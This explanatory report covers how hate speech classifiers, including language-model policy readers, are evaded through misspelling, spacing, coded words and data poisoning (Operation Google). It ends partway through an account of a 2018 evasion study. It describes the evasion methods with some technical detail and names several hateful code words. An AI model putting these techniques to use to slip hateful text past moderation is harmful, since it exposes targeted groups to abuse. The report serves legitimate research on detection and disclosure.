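# Evasion of hate speech classifiers and the publication of detection research

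## How hate speech classifiers work and what a published paper reveals

Hate speech is language that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexual orientation, but it has no single formal definition. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines it as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. The United States protects such speech under the First Amendment, while Britain, Canada and France have laws against it. Most large social media platforms ban it. They receive far more posts than people could read, so they rely on hate speech classifiers, or detectors, which are programs that score a text for how likely it is to be hateful.

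Anyone who wants to post abuse has a reason to find out how hate speech classifiers work. Evasion means changing a hateful text so that readers still understand it but the classifier no longer catches it. Some evaders use obfuscation, which changes how words look through spelling, spacing or symbols. Others use coded language, harmless-looking words that a group has agreed to read as insults. Researchers study the same weaknesses to repair them, but evaders can also read the findings they publish.

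### From a text to a decision

A classifier gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The platform treats any text that scores above the operator's chosen threshold as hateful, and removes it, hides it or sends it to a human moderator. Large platforms often act automatically only when the classifier has high confidence, and send doubtful cases to people. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as triage.

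Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful (the numbers are invented).

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 80 of 120, or 67%. The 40 acceptable posts in the flagged column are false positives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). It is 73% here, and it is high only when both precision and recall are high.

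If the people who wrote the 80 caught posts reword them and 20 of the new versions get through, the attack success rate is 20 of 80, or 25%. Recall drops from 80% to 60%. The 40 false positives remain, so precision also drops, to 60%. The operator can regain some recall by lowering the threshold, but the classifier then flags more posts that are acceptable, so the evasion also affects people who never wrote anything hateful.

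A classifier's precision can be much lower on ordinary traffic than on a test set with many hateful posts. In the table, a tenth of the posts are hateful. If only 10 in 1,000 were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 44 other posts, a precision of roughly 15%.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and policy readers

The oldest method is a word list. EFF, the American digital rights group, traces commercial moderation back to spam filters and keyword blacklists. The program searches each post for entries on its list. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) describes lists as easy to deploy and explain, since a moderator can point to the offending word. But lists ignore context and miss hate speech that contains no slur.

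Davidson's team showed how unreliable a word list can be when it tested Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. The team drew about 25,000 tweets containing terms from the list and had at least three paid workers label each one. Davidson and colleagues report that only 5% of the tweets were judged hateful by a majority of their labellers, and just 1.3% by all of them. Most of the rest were offensive but not hateful, and some were innocent, because the list included words like "bird". Word lists are also the easiest kind of classifier to evade, since they miss any spelling that nobody has entered. *Conversational Networks for Automatic Online Moderation* (2019) describes it as very common for users to disguise words to get round such filters.

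A trained classifier learns its rule from posts that people have labelled. Davidson's team built one from the same tweets. They turned each tweet into a row of numbers recording its words, word pairs and word triples (which counted for less if they appeared in many tweets), its parts of speech, its sentiment and reading level, and its hashtags, mentions and links. Logistic regression, a standard method, then learned a weight w for each feature x. The model adds the weighted features to a constant b and converts the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)). The team trained one model each for hate speech, offensive language that wasn't hate speech, and neither, and gave every tweet the label with the highest probability.

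The system reached an F1 of 0.90 across all three labels, but for hate speech alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. These lower scores had little effect on the overall figure because so few of the tweets were hateful. The errors were related to vocabulary, as the system tended to label hateful tweets without slurs or curse words as harmless and labeled quoted rap lyrics as hate speech.

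How easily people can evade a hate speech classifier depends heavily on whether it processes words or characters. A word-based neural network has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with the same placeholder. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) points out that the network therefore cannot distinguish a deliberately disguised insult from an innocent typing error. A character-based system cuts words into short overlapping runs of letters. "Terrible" and the misspelling "terribel" each contain six runs of three letters and share four of them, so the system can still match most of the word. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) added character features to word-based networks and improved detection on three datasets from Twitter and Wikipedia discussion pages. However, *Tackling Online Abuse* cites evidence that purely character-level models did worse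 than word-level models that started from pretrained word representations.

Transformers, the neural networks behind BERT and today's chatbots, were the next improvement. They process each word in the context of the words around it, and they start with general training on huge amounts of text. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models* (2026) calls them a breakthrough but notes that older methods remain competitive in some settings. When researchers train a transformer such as BERT on labelled posts, it still learns what counts as hate from those labels.

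The newest systems are designed to remove that dependence. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) explains that a conventional classifier learns its rule during training, so a change of policy can require new labelled data, whereas a large language model can be given the rule in plain words when it is used. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta. The prompt combines an instruction, the written policy and the post, and it can include details of the account. The model reasons through the policy step by step and gives a verdict, from which the system takes a probability of violation. The team sets the threshold on a separate set of examples to reach a target precision or recall. When a model has already reasoned to a conclusion, it tends to produce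 probabilities near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes few decisions. Liu and colleagues therefore sample several lines of reasoning for the same post and pool the results.

This approach is usually called policy-as-prompt. It appeals to platforms because they can change their rules by editing a sentence, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). The models can also be small. CoPE, which Chakrabarti and colleagues released for anyone to download, has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. In their tests on seven kinds of harm, including hate speech, it was at least as accurate as leading models about a hundred times its size.

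These models don't always do what the policy says. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves in a friendly sense. None of the systems reliably matched the labels given by labellers from those communities. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than it changed their decisions.

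### What platforms run in 2026

Neumann and colleagues describe machine learning classifiers as now the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, with people mostly handling edge cases and appeals. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), 94.1% of them were removed without human review. TikTok's moderation staff for the region has shrunk from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

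For the preceding half-year, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives a similar share and adds that 97.6% of the automated decisions later proved accurate. This is about as close as any large platform comes to publishing a precision figure. However, it covers every kind of rule violation, with regulated goods and mature themes the largest categories, and it does not measure recall. Neither number includes the hateful posts that nobody caught, which are the ones that successfully evaded detection.

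Meta is moving fastest towards language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would roll out more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which draws on the same report.

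In Meta's own tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers both accounts. Both could be true, since an average over all violations can improve while the hard cases get worse. Coded language is one of the hard cases. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, lists it with sarcasm and humour among the things language models still handle poorly.

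Older methods are still in use. A platform can run a word list, a trained classifier and a policy reader side by side, so a weakness found in a 2017 design may or may not affect a system running today.

### What a paper gives away

A detection paper can disclose anything from a bare idea to a working copy of the system. Each kind of disclosure is useful both to people who detect hate speech and to people who try to evade detection. In the table, a surrogate model is a local copy that someone trains to imitate another classifier's outputs.

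| Disclosure | Possible use to an evader | Possible use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Learning what kind of signal the system looks for | A method to adopt or improve |
| Features | Knowing which properties of a text to change | Seeing which properties are fragile |
| Training data | Finding kinds of hate that the examples lack; training a surrogate model | Training other classifiers; correcting bad labels |
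| Word lists | Knowing which words to avoid | A starting list; spotting entries that cause false positives |
| Error analysis | A description of posts that already get through | A list of what to repair first |
| Code | Seeing how the program cleans up a text before scoring it | Reproducing and checking the results |
| Model weights | Unlimited private testing, with the internals in view | Running the same tests first; a free classifier for small platforms |
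| Public scoring service | Trial and error on a live system | Protection without building anything; outside audits |

Davidson's paper explains the idea, lists the features, describes how the team collected and labelled the tweets, and goes through the errors by type. It also links to an online repository with a shortened, more precise version of the Hatebase list. The error analysis is probably the most useful part for both defenders and evaders. It shows that hate without slurs gets through, so defenders know to collect examples of it, though plenty of evaders must have guessed this already.

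Training data is the hardest thing to withdraw once published. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (2025) uses MetaHate, a collection that combines 36 existing hate speech datasets. Withholding one more dataset would do little to stop someone from training a classifier and practising evasion on it.

A scoring service gives users what security researchers call black-box access, meaning they can submit texts and see the scores but not the model's internals. A numerical score lets an evader see whether a small change helped, while a yes-or-no answer reveals only whether the text was flagged. Chance and Chang found that services differ in which they return. OpenAI's moderation service publishes its categories and returns a probability for each, but does not disclose the threshold that turns a probability into a decision. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, returns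 only yes-or-no answers.

A text that evades a published classifier may still be caught by a platform. Karg's *Would it stay up?* offers a public page where the CoPE model checks any text a visitor types against the written hate speech rules of nine platforms and shows how confident it is in each result. Karg warns that the results are one model's interpretation of the rules and don't indicate what the platforms actually remove. Whether a text that passes CoPE would stay up on TikTok, for example, depends on TikTok's undisclosed models and thresholds. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that platforms rarely release their internal test sets, and Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* adds that platforms have often refused to give details of their automation or made misleading statements about it. This secrecy makes published research less useful to evaders but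 more valuable to outsiders who want to know how well moderation works, since they have few other sources of information.

With policy readers, the rule that users read and the instruction that the model receives can now be nearly the same text. Neumann and colleagues suggest that some volunteer moderators may not want to disclose their prompts because they fear it would make circumvention easier. But a community that hides its prompt also keeps its members from seeing the rule that decides what they may post.

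### Where evaders learn

Whether a publication did harm depends on whether evaders learned from the research and whether they would have learned the same thing without it. If they would have, the paper at most saved them some time. Both questions are hard to answer because people who post abuse do not usually say where they learned a trick. The evidence has to come from dates, from posts that mention the research, or from a trick so unusual that it points to one paper.

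Evaders can also learn about detection from company announcements. In a March post, Meta promised enforcement in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and systems that adapt to changing code words and emoji meanings. An evader who reads this learns that code words have become riskier, and roughly when, but not which ones Meta's systems recognise.

People can also learn how to evade a classifier from the platform itself. Someone whose insult is removed can change a letter and post it again, which tests the live system at its actual threshold, something no paper offers. The poster sees only whether the post stayed up, but even that is informative. Of the rule-breaking content TikTok removed, 96.3% came down before any user reported it, according to figures Social Media Today cites from the company's first report under the EU's hate speech code, so a removal there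 usually reflects TikTok's own detection. People can learn more when a platform explains its removals. Meta's new support assistant is meant to help users see why a post came down, which is fair to people whose posts Meta removed by mistake but also useful to people testing the limits.

Users probably did not need published research to learn simple obfuscation. *Tackling Online Abuse* recounts that researchers were already reporting disguised spellings in abusive posts in 2015 and 2016, before Davidson's paper appeared. A user can discover by trial and error that a filter misses a misspelled word. Finding a weakness that shows up only after thousands of scored attempts takes much longer that way, and a paper or an open scoring service could save an evader much of that work.

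## Operation Google and later coded language: what evaders learned, and from where

In September 2016, users of the message board 4chan organised a campaign against a new abuse classifier from Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Researchers happened to be collecting the board's posts at the time, and a journalist found parts of the discussion in an archive, so we know a fair amount about what the organisers had heard about the classifier and where.

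### From a news story to a campaign

Jigsaw called its tool Conversation AI; its Perspective service came later. The company's president, Jared Cohen, introduced the tool in an interview with Wired, and other outlets picked up the story. *Google Is Fighting Internet Trolls With AI* (Rowe, 19 September 2016) repeated the team's claim that the tool was 92% accurate and already better than human moderators. SiliconANGLE's *Google subsidiary Jigsaw uses machine learning to fight online harassment* (2016) reported Cohen's view that it recognised abusive language far more accurately than keyword filters.

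On 22 September a thread on /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, called for "Operation Google", in which users would replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies and post the results on Twitter and other sites. "Google" stood for black people and "Skype" for Jews. According to Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online*, the post that seems to have started the campaign was titled "RIP alt-right trolls, SkyNet is coming for you". The alt-right was a loose far-right movement, and SkyNet is the hostile computer system in the Terminator films.

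Kantrowitz, in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, searched a 4chan archive and found that the discussion grew under a link to a post about Jigsaw. Some participants cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as an example of how racists could manipulate an AI system. So the organisers had read publicity about one system and remembered the public failure of another, but nothing in the coverage suggests that they had read any research on how classifiers work.

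### Hiding from the filter, or breaking it

Couts, in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, found that the organisers at first wanted everyone to know what the code words meant. They hoped that Google's AI would learn to associate the words with the slurs, and that Google would then censor its own name. Security researchers call this kind of attack data poisoning, because it corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Many reports described the code as a way to get abuse past moderation, which was not quite right, because many people started using the words in earnest only later.

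Poisoning a classifier and hiding from it are conflicting aims. A trained classifier, such as the one Davidson's team built, learns a weight for each word from labelled posts. To poison it, users have to get many posts that use "google" as an insult into the training data, and labellers have to recognise those posts as hateful. The weight for "google" then rises, and the classifier starts to flag innocent posts that mention the company. To hide, users need labellers and moderators to see nothing wrong with the word, so that its weight stays near zero. A widely shared list of code words therefore helps users poison the classifier but undermines their attempts to hide from it.

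Jigsaw's Conversation AI was also barely in use. Quartz reported that it was flagging comments only on the New York Times website, and Google Search did not use it. Fortune (2017) was still reporting in January that the Times could soon use it more widely. Jigsaw was training its models on millions of comments from the Times and Wikipedia, so abusive tweets would probably never have reached the training data. Conversation AI could not have removed anything from Twitter either, which had its own tools.

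Couts and Quartz assured readers, without offering test results, that the plan would fail because Conversation AI could tell from context whether "google" meant the company or the insult. An experiment by other researchers on the same code words suggests that this was harder than the two articles implied.

### How far the words spread

*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, by Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, compares /pol/ before and after the call, using threads collected from the end of June 2016 onward. On 22 September "google" appeared at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost twice. By 26 September the burst had died down, but both words remained more common than before and seemed to have entered the board's vocabulary.

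Use of the two slurs that these words were supposed to replace did not noticeably change. Users had adopted the new words as a joke, which makes sense on a board where nobody needed to disguise slurs. Moderation on /pol/ was lax, and about 12% of its posts contained a term from the Hatebase list, compared with 2.2% of tweets.

Hine and colleagues also searched a 1% sample of public tweets, about 60 million, for five hashtags connected with the campaign. On the busiest day, 23 September, the most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of about 3 million tweets. That scales up to roughly 500 tweets across the whole of Twitter, which the researchers remark is somewhat at odds with the amount of press coverage.

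Hashtags are a good measure of how publicly people promoted a campaign, and by that measure Operation Google barely existed outside 4chan. But they are likely to miss people who used the code words to get insults past a filter, since those people had no reason to add a campaign slogan. Finding them requires searching for the code words themselves and working out which uses are insults.

### Telling the insult from the company name

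Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, tried to do this. They collected over a million tweets containing the known code words, starting from 23 September 2016, and kept about 250,000 unique English ones. A word list would have been useless because every entry would be an ordinary word that most people use innocently.

The researchers labelled tweets by hand until they had 1,048 hateful and 951 harmless examples, all containing at least one of the code words. A tweet counted as hateful only if it used a code word to target a community. In one tweet labelled harmless, somebody warned a racist that everyone knew what the words meant and that the account wouldn't last. The researchers then recorded which common words appeared in each tweet and trained a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two groups. In each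 of ten rounds, they trained the model on nine tenths of the tweets and tested it on the rest.

The model labelled 79.4% of the tweets correctly. It caught 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets, a recall of 83%, and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 harmless ones. Its precision on hateful tweets was 79%, but this depends on a test set in which more than half the tweets were hateful. If only one in ten tweets containing these words were hateful, the same error rates would produce about 83 correct flags and 223 wrong ones per 1,000 tweets, a precision of 27%. An operator could use a model like this to choose posts for human review, but its precision would be too low for deleting posts without review.

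Coded tweets could be recognized by the rest of their text, since a code word replaces only the name of the target. Hateful tweets were more likely to contain Donald Trump's campaign slogan, the hashtag of the alt-right, violent verbs, or the triple parentheses that antisemites were then putting around the names of Jews. But each of these signals was weak, with no correlation above 0.15, and some are risky to rely on. A classifier that has learned to associate the campaign slogan with hate will be more likely to flag a tweet in which a supporter uses the slogan and mentions a Skype call.

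Magu and colleagues also ran the model on 23,401 further tweets to find accounts that used the code repeatedly. They found no new code words in those accounts, perhaps because the old ones still worked. Some of the paper's dates conflict with the election calendar. It says the collection ended on 18 October, a week after the presidential election, but the election took place on 8 November. It also links a peak around 4 October to the second presidential debate, which was on 9 October.

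### What a ban teaches

The participants in Operation Google reacted to a system that most of them had never encountered. More often, people change their wording after a platform has blocked something, and the clearest early evidence comes from outside hate speech. Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users began misspelling them. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues, which found that posts under the new spellings discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts by the larger community of people with eating disorders. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and sending anyone who selected them to a page with links to help organisations.

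A user who searches for a hashtag and finds it blocked knows exactly which word to change, while someone whose post disappears has to guess which part of it caused the problem. Instagram had also blacklisted words related to racism, and people searching for those very likely noticed the blocks too, although the study did not cover them.

Odd spellings can mark membership of a community as well as evade detection. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, examined over two million Instagram posts from the same community and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They treat spelling as one way a community builds solidarity and sets itself apart from outsiders. A variant can begin as a way round a ban and survive because it shows who belongs, so the number of variants in circulation overstates the amount of evasion.

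*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how this process had developed a decade later. Platforms ban terms, and users coin new ones to evade the bans. Users also communicate through pictures and sounds, which a text classifier does not process.

Something similar happened on TikTok, where Richards (2022) reported for the watchdog group Media Matters that users posting neo-Nazi videos were getting round banned terms with simple variations. Within two days of the report, one video and two of the misspelled hashtags she had named were gone, while other misspellings stayed active. Publishing the report helped the platform in this case, but only with the examples it had pointed out.

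Researchers call much of this wording algospeak, words that people change or invent so that a moderation algorithm will not recognise them. Most of the research on it concerns people who are not posting abuse. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* and found that they largely tried to anticipate how the algorithm would read their videos. The creators used algospeak to avoid what they saw as unjustified penalties on subjects such as lesbian identity, while keeping their videos findable for their audience. The same team found in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) that the disguises often got in the way of making good content.

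In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Klug also expects any single disguise to be short-lived, because TikTok soon detects a respelled word and people move to a new one. These creators could see only what happened to their own posts, but that was enough for them to keep adapting. People who post hate get the same feedback. The overlap also makes moderation harder, because a classifier that treats disguised spelling as a sign of bad intent will flag health educators along with racists.

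### From the forums to everyone else

People may use coded language to avoid social disapproval as well as platform enforcement. Jeffrey Kopstein, a co-author of research summarised by the UCI School of Social Sciences (2025), says openly antisemitic remarks can lead to consequences ranging from social ostracism to removal from a platform. In the online groups his team studied, a small fraction of members posted overtly antisemitic content, while more than a third posted implicitly antisemitic content. Kopstein says implicit content has been increasing, especially on moderated platforms. This is consistent with enforcement pushing people towards code, but moderated platforms also have larger and more mixed audiences, and speakers might be careful in front of them even without enforcement.

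The largest recent study of how such words spread is *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that monitors extremism. It used about 305,000 posts that ISD had classified as antisemitic, collected from more than 15 platforms and forums between September 2025 and March 2026. Benzoni uses the title phrase to describe how a word moves from an extremist forum into ordinary conversation while insiders still recognise its original meaning.

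Benzoni tracks four expressions that had spread to different extents. The most overt, a family of compound slurs, remained mostly on 4chan, where nearly three quarters of all uses appeared. A made-up number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust circulated on forums for years at a steady rate. Its use on X rose sharply in October 2023, as the war in Gaza unfolded.

A third term began as a conspiracy theory about Jews and processed food. Health and wellness creators picked it up, and many of its current users seem to know little about its origin. One creator used it in 37 videos in six months. The fourth is the suffix "-maxxing", which moved from misogynist forums into general slang about self-improvement. Antisemites have since begun attaching it to their own words.

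The pattern suggests that a word needs an innocent reading to spread. But four hand-picked examples cannot show how often this happens, and Benzoni says that most new terms die out on the forum where they were coined. The platform comparisons are also rough, because ISD kept only 20% of the 4chan posts it had collected. As a result, 4chan makes up about a quarter of the data, while Benzoni estimates its real share at closer to 60%.

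Benzoni argues that neither blocklists nor newer systems can keep up with coded language. The newer systems convert a post into numbers that represent its meaning and flag it if those numbers are close to those of known violations. A coded word that has passed into ordinary talk about food will have numbers close to those of other talk about food, so the system can miss it. The argument is plausible, but Benzoni reports no test of such a system.

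ISD searched for candidate posts with about 1,000 keywords, then used a purpose-built language model to sort the matches, of which only 30–50% were relevant. The model reached an F1 of 0.87 against human labels, so a language model with a detailed definition can do reasonably well on posts that contain known terms. But the keyword search cannot find a code word that nobody at ISD has heard of yet.

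Some white supremacists don't seem to adapt their language at all. Hemphill's *Very Fine People* compared about 275,000 posts from the white nationalist forum Stormfront with about 756,000 tweets from an alt-right network and about 510,000 ordinary Reddit comments. The extremists wrote much the same way on Stormfront as on Twitter. They swore less than other users, which helps posts get past classifiers that rely on offensive words, but they did so on their own forum too. Hemphill could not tell whether any of the same people were in both groups, so individuals may still change their wording from site to site. Even so, the study gives a reason not to assume that every hateful post a classifier misses is a deliberate evasion.

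### Why a code has to be taught

A code word is only useful if the intended readers understand it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure the trade-off between evading detection and being understood. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one in seven ways, such as respelling, paraphrase and code words. Applying each kind of alteration at five levels of intensity gave 700 versions. They then had seven language models classify each version as misinformation or not, and try to reconstruct the original words.

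For each kind of alteration, the team fitted a curve of the form 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))), where x is the level of alteration, roughly the number of changed words. The steepness of the curve is set by k, and x₀ is the level at which half of the sentences have escaped detection or half of the meaning can no longer be recovered.

Fillies and colleagues report results for GPT-4o-mini in the most detail. Half of the sentences escaped its detection after about 2.7 code words, but it lost the meaning much sooner, at about 0.85. With a single unfamiliar code word inserted, the model could reconstruct the original only 40% of the time. It could usually still recover the meaning of respelled words, and it still flagged over 80% of those sentences at the highest level.

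The "readers" in this experiment were language models, and the subject was misinformation, so the numbers don't apply to people reading hate speech. The models also had no chance to learn the code beforehand. Members of a real group have what Fillies and colleagues call common ground, which lets them follow wording that would baffle a stranger. Someone has to create that common ground by explaining the code, and on a public platform a moderator can read the explanation too.

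Users explain codes to each other in public. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe read comments on a single TikTok video for *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, a study that the extremism research network VOX-Pol published in November 2025. The video, posted by the Daily Mail, showed a speech by Elon Musk at Donald Trump's inauguration, including a gesture that set off a long argument about its meaning. It had 70 million views and 131,000 comments within days. The researchers found comments that used numbers, emoji and respelled Nazi greetings to express support for Nazism or contempt for minorities, and some commenters were teaching others how to use these codes correctly.

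The study is quite limited, though it is often read as evidence of how evasion works on TikTok. Gentile and Gomez O’Keefe do not say how many comments they collected or coded, and they infer from the wording that commenters wanted to avoid removal. They could also see only the comments that were still up, so any code that TikTok had learned to remove would be missing from their sample, and nobody can tell from the comments how many such codes there were.

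4chan users give each other more elaborate advice. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2024) describes a post in which a user set out a strategy for building convincing fake accounts on X, TikTok and Reddit to spread antisemitic content among black users. Such advice is more about people and platforms than classifiers, and its readers needed no technical knowledge to follow it.

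### After outsiders learn the code

A code word is much less useful for hiding hate speech once outsiders know it. A platform can add examples to its training data or name the word in its written policy, and moderators can recognize it in reported posts. Quartz noted that other users can also shame people who use a known code. That happened with Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that became a symbol of the alt-right and that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) then listed as a hate symbol. Jews and their supporters adopted the triple parentheses as a sign of solidarity. A code can also become less useful to insiders when the wider public starts using it. Benzoni quotes a user on X who complained that ordinary people had spread the food term so widely that it had lost its original meaning.

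A coded word still gives some cover if it also has an innocent use. The ADL publishes a list of phrases, symbols and numbers that extremists use, and warns that many uses of them are harmless and have to be judged in context. A platform that blocked all of them would remove a lot of ordinary posts. People can also deny a coded meaning after it has been exposed. After a candidate for governor of Florida used the food term at a campaign event, he first claimed ignorance when questioned, then said he had used it because it was funny. He denies being antisemitic.

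A slur is unlikely to hurt someone who doesn't understand it, so an abuser who wants to intimidate someone is better off using a code that the target knows, provided the classifier still doesn't flag it. From the start, the organisers of Operation Google wanted people to recognise their code words.

Recruitment doesn't require secrecy either. *Substitution* (Risius, 2024) describes posts on X that repeat well-known antisemitic conspiracy theories but name the Chinese in place of Jews. Commenters recognized the substitution immediately, and several said so. Others joined in with jokes, and some earnestly tried to correct the poster's facts. All of these replies count as engagement, which leads recommendation systems to promote a post, and one such post got millions of views. Risius says that naming a different group also makes the posts harder to detect, though he reports no classifier test.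 He leaves open whether the Chinese work as a substitute because classifiers are less sensitive to threats against them or because the stereotypes don't fit them.

People who don't know a code can also spread it. GNET (2023) describes how users joined a TikTok trend about hunting gnomes without understanding its antisemitic meaning. Some of them later deleted their videos and apologised. VOX-Pol's *Hollow‑Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok* reports on a network of more than 43,000 videos about Agartha, a mythical kingdom inside the earth. It describes how far-right users in this network mix ironic jokes and brief glimpses of extremist symbols with fantasy imagery, which lets them reach large, young audiences without triggering moderation or putting viewers off. Newcomers who ask what the joke means can then learn it from an insider.

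People who use such codes are not always anonymous. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026) opens with a local politician from Germany's far-right AfD party who shared a video on Instagram in February 2026. The video alluded to the old lie that Jews drink children's blood, with an emoji next to the word "elite" to make the point.

### Do evaders read detection papers?

There appears to be no documented case of an abusive poster citing a detection paper as the source of an evasion trick. The nearest evidence shows that some abusive posters know researchers are watching them. In *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), an interview study of harassment against researchers, one researcher who had studied 4chan recalled users writing "we know you guys are studying us" on the boards where the researcher was collecting data.

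In *The challenges of studying 4chan and the Alt-Right*, Colley and Moore (2022) describe a workshop they ran at King's College London in 2019 on how to study 4chan. One participant turned out to be a 4chan user, who started a thread about the workshop on /pol/ while it was still going on. The thread attracted a lot of attention. But the workshop was about studying a community, so a report on it would have been of little use to anyone trying to get a post past a classifier.

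Download figures are no more conclusive. Matthias J. Becker, a linguist who studies antisemitism, told Hendrix (2026), in *Matthias J. Becker on the Launch of Digital Hate Review*, that people had accessed his team's open lexicon of antisemitic language nearly half a million times. Teachers, moderators and journalists presumably account for much of this, but nobody knows how many visitors were antisemites. Experienced antisemites would learn little from a lexicon about codes they had invented themselves, but they could learn which codes moderators now recognise, and newcomers could learn the vocabulary. News coverage carries the same risk and reaches a far bigger audience. Quartz's article on Operation Google, for example, linked to a fuller list of the code words.

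The lack of documented cases of evaders using research is only weak evidence that they ignore it. 4chan deletes its threads after a short time, and Kantrowitz found that some of the posts about Operation Google were already gone. Much of the planning may take place in private chats. But the sources found in these cases are a news story, a blocked hashtag, a removed video and advice from other users, which are enough to explain every kind of disguise the studies recorded.

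## Seven published classifiers tested with misspellings, spacing and harmless words

Two years after Operation Google, researchers at Aalto University in Finland and the University of Padua in Italy tested evasion systematically. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers, altered hateful texts in six simple ways, and measured how well the classifiers still caught them. The designs date from 2017 and 2018, so the scores are a poor guide to the classifiers platforms run in 2026. The underlying weaknesses have lasted longer, and later researchers have looked for them in newer models.

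### Seven classifiers from four papers

Two of the seven classifiers, both from a Wikipedia project on personal attacks, count runs of one to five characters. The other five work with words. One is the three-label logistic regression that Davidson's team built. Another is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of the earlier words. The last three use the same design, CNN+GRU, and differ only in their training data. In this design, one layer picks out patterns in short runs of words and the next processes those patterns in order.

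| Dataset | Source | Hateful texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Wikipedia comments | 13,590 personal attacks | 102,274 |
| T1 | Davidson's tweets, three labels | 1,430 | 19,190 offensive, 4,163 neither |
| T1* | The same tweets, two labels | 1,430 | 23,353 |
| T2 | Tweets | 5,013 racist or sexist | 10,796 |
| T3 | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 414 | 2,021 |

Before altering any text, the team tested each two-label classifier on the other datasets. When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, the designs scored almost alike, with an average F1 of 0.85 to 0.87 on the Wikipedia comments. They did badly on unfamiliar data. The character-based logistic regression trained on Wikipedia scored 0.86 there and between 0.24 and 0.50 on the tweets. A change of website or topic can therefore lower scores sharply even when nobody has disguised the text.

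The team also ran tweets that were offensive but not hateful through five of the classifiers. Four of them labelled most of these tweets as hateful. The CNN+GRU model trained on T3 labelled 89% correctly, but only because its vocabulary was so small. It replaced over 40% of the words in an average tweet with the placeholder for unknown words, which it had learned to associate with harmless text. Making a word unrecognisable to such a model therefore also pushes the text towards the harmless label.

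Gröndahl and colleagues assumed that the evader controls the whole text but cannot see inside the model. Only one of the six changes required knowledge of the training data, and a program could make all six without seeing the classifier's scores. The team relied on earlier reading research for the claim that people would still understand the altered texts, and did not test this on readers.

### Why the changes work

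For two of the changes, the team altered the spelling of words, either by swapping letters within a word or by replacing letters with digits that look like them. A word-based model usually replaces the altered word with the placeholder for unknown words, while a character-based model can still match many of its letter sequences.

The team also changed the boundaries between words, either by putting a space inside each word or by deleting every space in the text. If someone writes "wemeetatnoon", a word-based model receives only one unknown word. A character-based model still receives "mee", "eet", "noo" and "oon". It loses only the character sequences that contained a space, though these can be useful because they show how words begin and end.

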